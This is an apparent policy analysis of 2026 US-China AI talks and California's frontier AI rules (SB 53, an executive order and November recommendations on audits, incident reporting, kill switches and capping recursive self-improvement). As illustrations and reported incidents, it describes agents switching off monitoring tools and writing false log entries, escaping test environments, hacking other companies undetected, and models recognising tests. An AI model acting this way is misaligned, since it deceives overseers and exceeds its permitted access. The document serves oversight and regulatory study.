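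China's foreign ministry also prefers a broader approach. On 28 September a reporter suggested to its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, that the new dialogue followed the narrower American model, which focuses on safety and warnings. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). In July, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they thought more controls would only make China self-sufficient sooner. Officials who share these views have little reason to hurry the talks.

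### Slowing down and checking

In their September 2026 exchange, Singer and his Carnegie colleague Anton Leicht discussed what it would take to slow AI development. Leicht said the companies would first have to define "slower", perhaps as a limit on their models' abilities or on the computing power they use. They would then need a way to check compliance, such as placing independent evaluators inside each company with access to its models, records and internal messages. Governments would have to support the arrangement and eventually extend it to other countries.

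Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking for the tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Singer focused on verification tools, which would let a company prove that it was keeping its word. He wanted more investment in them, although he said it was not yet clear what was technically possible, or which tools would be most useful within a country or between countries.

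Checking would be harder between states. An evaluator working for Beijing inside an American company could see the secrets Singer wants to keep out of the talks, and an American evaluator in China would raise the same problem. A verified slowdown would therefore need either tools that reveal very little or much more openness than he proposed in May. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites Cold War work on verification as a precedent for sharing methods before negotiating particular outcomes.

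Singer attributed Beijing's "fearmongering" reply partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. He expected that Beijing might change its position as Chinese companies found dangers in their own models. That is plausible, but Beijing gave this reply the month after the Kimi K3 incident in Britain, so one warning was not enough. Washington was also an obstacle, since Trump, as Leicht pointed out, had shown no interest in slowing down. Singer left open whether China would use an American slowdown to gain ground.

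### What the two governments agreed in 2026

At their May summit in Beijing, the United States and China agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement five days after the leaders met but set no agenda (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

China's commerce ministry said the first exchange on AI took place in September as part of trade talks (Qin, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). Bessent said the two sides wanted a shared understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control, and an emergency hotline (Sing Tao Daily, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制*, 2026). Days later, Trump hosted Xi in Washington. The two governments established a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to the White House's *President Donald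 J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

Neither government has publicly explained what prompted the channel. Huxiu's commentator linked it, based only on the timing, to a near-miss that CNN had reported a week earlier. In the spring, an AI-written intelligence report had wrongly claimed that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The case shows why the two governments need to agree on what counts as an incident, since a hotline for military mistakes would need different people from one for models that escape their developers' control.

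By mid-November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Bessent came closest to Singer's proposal in a 10 November speech, which appears in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. Neither account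 mentions experts comparing tests. On 19 November, Trump also spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The plan to discuss testing and the decision to leave out chips both match Singer's recommendations. The dialogue otherwise differs from his proposal. It covers AI's benefits as well as its risks, it began in a trade forum, where bargaining is normal, and its clearest result so far concerns military decisions. In May, Singer had not asked for an incident channel. There is also no evidence that he influenced any of this. AI was already on the Beijing agenda when his article appeared, and others were calling for similar talks.

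By early December the dialogue formally existed, but neither government was known to have announced an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

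## California's frontier AI policy from the 2025 report to the 2026 proposals

Checking a developer's safety claims is easier within one jurisdiction, because a government can order the company to answer questions. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues advised California on how to check these claims. Three months later, the state enacted a law similar to what they had advised. After a year of serious incidents, California officials now want stricter rules.

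### The 2025 report

To ease the evidence dilemma, Bommasani and colleagues recommended rules that produce evidence. If developers have to disclose how they test their models and report what goes wrong, officials can better judge whether tougher rules are necessary. Singer and Bommasani made a similar case in *Science* that summer with a larger group of academics.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy accepts evidence other than past harm. It points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. Simulations, historical comparisons and red-team tests can all justify a rule, according to the report. But it also tells officials to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

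The California Report on Frontier AI Policy draws its historical argument mainly from three industries. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, which limited consumers' choices and undermined state efforts to protect them. Energy companies documented the risks of climate change internally, which the report cites as a reason to have outsiders assess such risks. The internet's early designers made technical choices that persisted even as new dangers emerged, so the report calls for developers and governments to consider safety early. It also briefly cites pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that supported both innovation and public trust.

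The tobacco and energy cases are good arguments for disclosure, because the companies knew things that the public did not. They provide little evidence of how dangerous AI is, and The California Report on Frontier AI Policy adds that AI companies may not share those industries' motives. The internet case can be used to argue both for and against early regulation, because if early choices last, early mistakes in regulation last too.

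The California Report on Frontier AI Policy calls its approach "trust but verify". Developers would design their own safety practices, because they know their models best, but they would have to publish information about those practices. The report found the industry especially opaque about how it acquires data, keeps models secure, tests them before release and tracks their effects afterwards.

Companies may leave out bad news, so the report also called for evidence from other people. Outside researchers who test a model in good faith would get legal protection, known as a "safe harbour". Employees who reported dangers would be protected from retaliation. A reporting system would collect reports of harms that appeared after release, much as drug regulators collect reports of side effects, and existing agencies could then act on them.

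Officials could decide which developers to cover with thresholds such as the computing power used to train a model or the number of its users. Computing power is a rough guide, since DeepSeek's R1 had just shown that developers could reach a given level of performance with less of it. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy advised the state to update its thresholds over time and, if necessary, change what they measure.

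Between the report's draft in March and its final version in June, there were growing signs that models could help novices make weapons. In one study, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Models could also often detect when they were being tested, so tests might understate the danger. That is a problem for any policy that relies on companies' test results, and one reason to collect reports of what models do in ordinary use.

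### What SB 53 adopted

The report took no position on any bill. Three weeks after it came out, State Senator Scott Wiener expanded an existing bill, SB 53. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his office said the changes built on the "trust, but verify" approach. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its most demanding requirements apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, and then follow it. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and summarize for the state the risks they see in using their models internally.

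The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for breaking its own framework. The maximum for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

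Legislators adopted the report's ideas on disclosure, incident reporting and thresholds, and required a state department to recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year. They did much less about verification. SB 53 contains no safe harbour for outside researchers. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement in response to opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Late amendments also reduced the range of whistleblowers protected, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law mainly protects employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks.

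### From discovery to the state's inbox

Suppose a large developer uses one of its frontier models as an agent to maintain internal software. On 1 March, an engineer reads the logs and finds that the agent has been switching off a monitoring tool and writing false entries to hide this. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this behaviour.

The company must first decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". The law lists four kinds, and three require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company's own staff make that judgement.

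If they decide that the incident qualifies, the company has 15 days from discovery, until 16 March, to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. The report must include the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. If the agent had created an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have had 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

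The office then reviews the report and can share it with other parts of government. The public cannot obtain it through a records request, because the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts such reports from the state's public records law. People will see only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. If the company stays silent, *SB 53* protects a safety employee who goes to the attorney general, but not a contractor who saw the same logs.

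The reporting requirements have a gap. If the agent had broken out of a test environment and copied files from another company's server without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report.

### How to make the law work

Soon after Newsom signed SB 53, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) presented it in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* as a blueprint for transparency rules that generate evidence. Thirteen months later, Singer was the lead writer of *Trust but Verify*, a longer study of how to implement the law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues think California's first decisions about the law will shape how the state manages AI risk for years, and they focus on three of those decisions.

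One question is which companies to cover. A revenue threshold spares small firms, but it can miss a well-funded laboratory that has little revenue yet. Another is how detailed a safety framework should be. Outsiders cannot check whether a company follows a vague framework, but SB 53 punishes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so precise commitments carry more legal risk than vague ones. The state can correct this only by requiring a minimum level of detail.

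The third decision is how to triage information about incidents. The state needs to hear about near misses, which could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, but if it asks for everything, a few serious warnings may get lost among minor faults.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" but say it should not be the last. They say California still needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, and fuller reports of serious incidents. It also has to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human input. They warn that fully automating AI research could cause an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in capability.

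Several contributors to the study have since joined organisations with a stake in its conclusions. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 report, is now at Anthropic, and the adviser Dean Ball is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another author, has joined the state office that receives incident reports. The study lists these moves as having come after the work. They show how small the pool of experts is, which will matter when the state needs independent evaluators.

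### Why the state went further

Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026 without waiting for the study. The order cited apparent attempts to use AI products to create biological weapons. It also described AI agents that had defeated their developers' security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. One cyberattack involved hundreds of agents, according to CalMatters' *California will need more than a ‘kill switch’* (2026).

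Newsom gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to examine four changes: placing independent evaluators inside large developers' laboratories, having outsiders verify safety documents, requiring a "kill switch", and making companies report more kinds of loss of control.

He also sped up two laws he had signed that month. SB 813 lets the state certify independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models and systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. Under SB 813, a company that chooses to be audited can cite the audit in court if it is later sued over harm, but the audit does not settle the case. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027.

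The agency responded on 18 November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Singer helped draft. The main changes appear below, with some details from Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

| Subject | SB 53 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Large developers write their own and must follow them | The state sets a minimum for all AI developers |
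| Outside checks | None required | Licensed organisations test and verify during training, development and deployment |
| Critical incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 48 hours, with more incidents covered |
| Whistleblowers | Mainly employees who handle critical safety risks | Contractors and former employees too |
| Shutdown | No required capability | Developers of large systems prove they can shut models down; the state can order it in an emergency |
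| Automated AI research | Summaries of risks from internal use | Developers disclose the computing power they use for it; the state can cap recursive self-improvement |

In the hypothetical case above, the company would have to report by 3 March instead of 16 March, and the contractor could safely speak up.

The largest change is who decides what counts as safe. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues left the design of safety practices to developers, and SB 53 did the same. Under the agency proposal, disclosure would remain, but the state would set minimum standards and independent bodies would check that companies meet them. The proposal would revive compulsory audits and a shutdown mechanism, which Lawfare lists among the provisions of the vetoed SB 1047. The agency's power to cap recursive self-improvement would go further.

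That cap responds to a worry inside the industry. In July, AI company employees called for the tools to control the pace of automated research. They believed their employers were close to automating research fully, according to the Institute for Progress. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, described the proposal as a ban on recursive self-improvement. The Governor's office describes it as a power to impose limits, which officials might never use.

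Each of the three needs that Singer, Bateman and colleagues identified has a counterpart in the agency's recommendations, so they and the agency agree on where SB 53 falls short. It is less clear whether they agree on the remedy. In their summary, Singer and his co-authors ask California to respond to recursive self-improvement but do not mention a cap.

The verifiers' independence would matter a great deal. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The agency would let the state revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence, and it suggested that officials could assign auditors to companies. It left legislators to decide who selects and pays the auditors. If companies keep choosing their own auditors, they can favour lenient ones.

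### Too weak, too heavy or not California's job?

A month before SB 53 took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law is too weak. The group objected that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the attorney general would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

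SB 53's defenders can reply that its disclosures are enforceable, since a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty, and that they give legislators something to build on. This is a fair defence of SB 53 as a first step, but in 2026 it became a much weaker argument for leaving the law unchanged. Some of the agents' hacking went unnoticed for months, and a company cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. The state has in effect accepted the group's main criticism by recommending compulsory verification.

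Developers have worried more about the burden. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* says technology companies "vehemently opposed" SB 1047, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53. Legislators had already added a revenue threshold to protect start-ups, first at $100 million and then at the final $500 million. The objection has little force against SB 53 because the law covers so few companies and mostly requires them to produce documents and reports.

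The objection applies more strongly to the new proposals, because a minimum standard for all AI developers could reach firms that SB 53 exempts, and continuous testing costs more than publishing a framework. The agency would also add a surcharge to auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Even so, Anthropic has welcomed part of the plan. Cuéllar, now its chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged by the report's contribution on independent evaluation. His statement does not commit Anthropic to supporting the shutdown power or the cap.

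The Trump administration's objection is about jurisdiction. According to Moses, the Justice Department has a litigation task force whose targets include California's AI laws. A single national rule would spare companies from following different rules in each state, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and diplomats that states lack. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes frontier AI laws that New York and Illinois have now enacted, so companies could face conflicting requirements.

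In 2025, Singer told The Verge that federal discussion of AI had "completely shifted" since the March draft, and that California could help lead a "harmonization effort" among states (*California is trying to regulate its AI giants*). Bommasani and colleagues wanted state policy to leave room for federal rules that offered comparable protection. Newsom asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

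While there is no federal law on frontier AI, the case for state rules on disclosure and testing is strong, because without them there would be no binding rules. The case for a state cap on recursive self-improvement is weaker, because a developer might move the work elsewhere and foreign laboratories would be unaffected. The employees who raised the alarm in July had asked the US government to build the capacity to pace this research through international coordination, which California cannot provide. A shutdown order would not affect copies of open-weight models that other people already hold.

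### Where legislation stands

By early December 2026, SB 53 was in force, and SB 813 and AB 1405 were law but not yet in operation. The November recommendations had no legal force. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, but new California laws usually take effect the following January. Acting sooner would require an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or another route such as the state budget or an executive order. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

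Newsom leaves office in January. The Governor's office included a statement from his successor, Xavier Becerra, in *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supportive reactions. Becerra promised to move quickly and said he would work with legislators on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. He did not mention a cap on recursive self-improvement.
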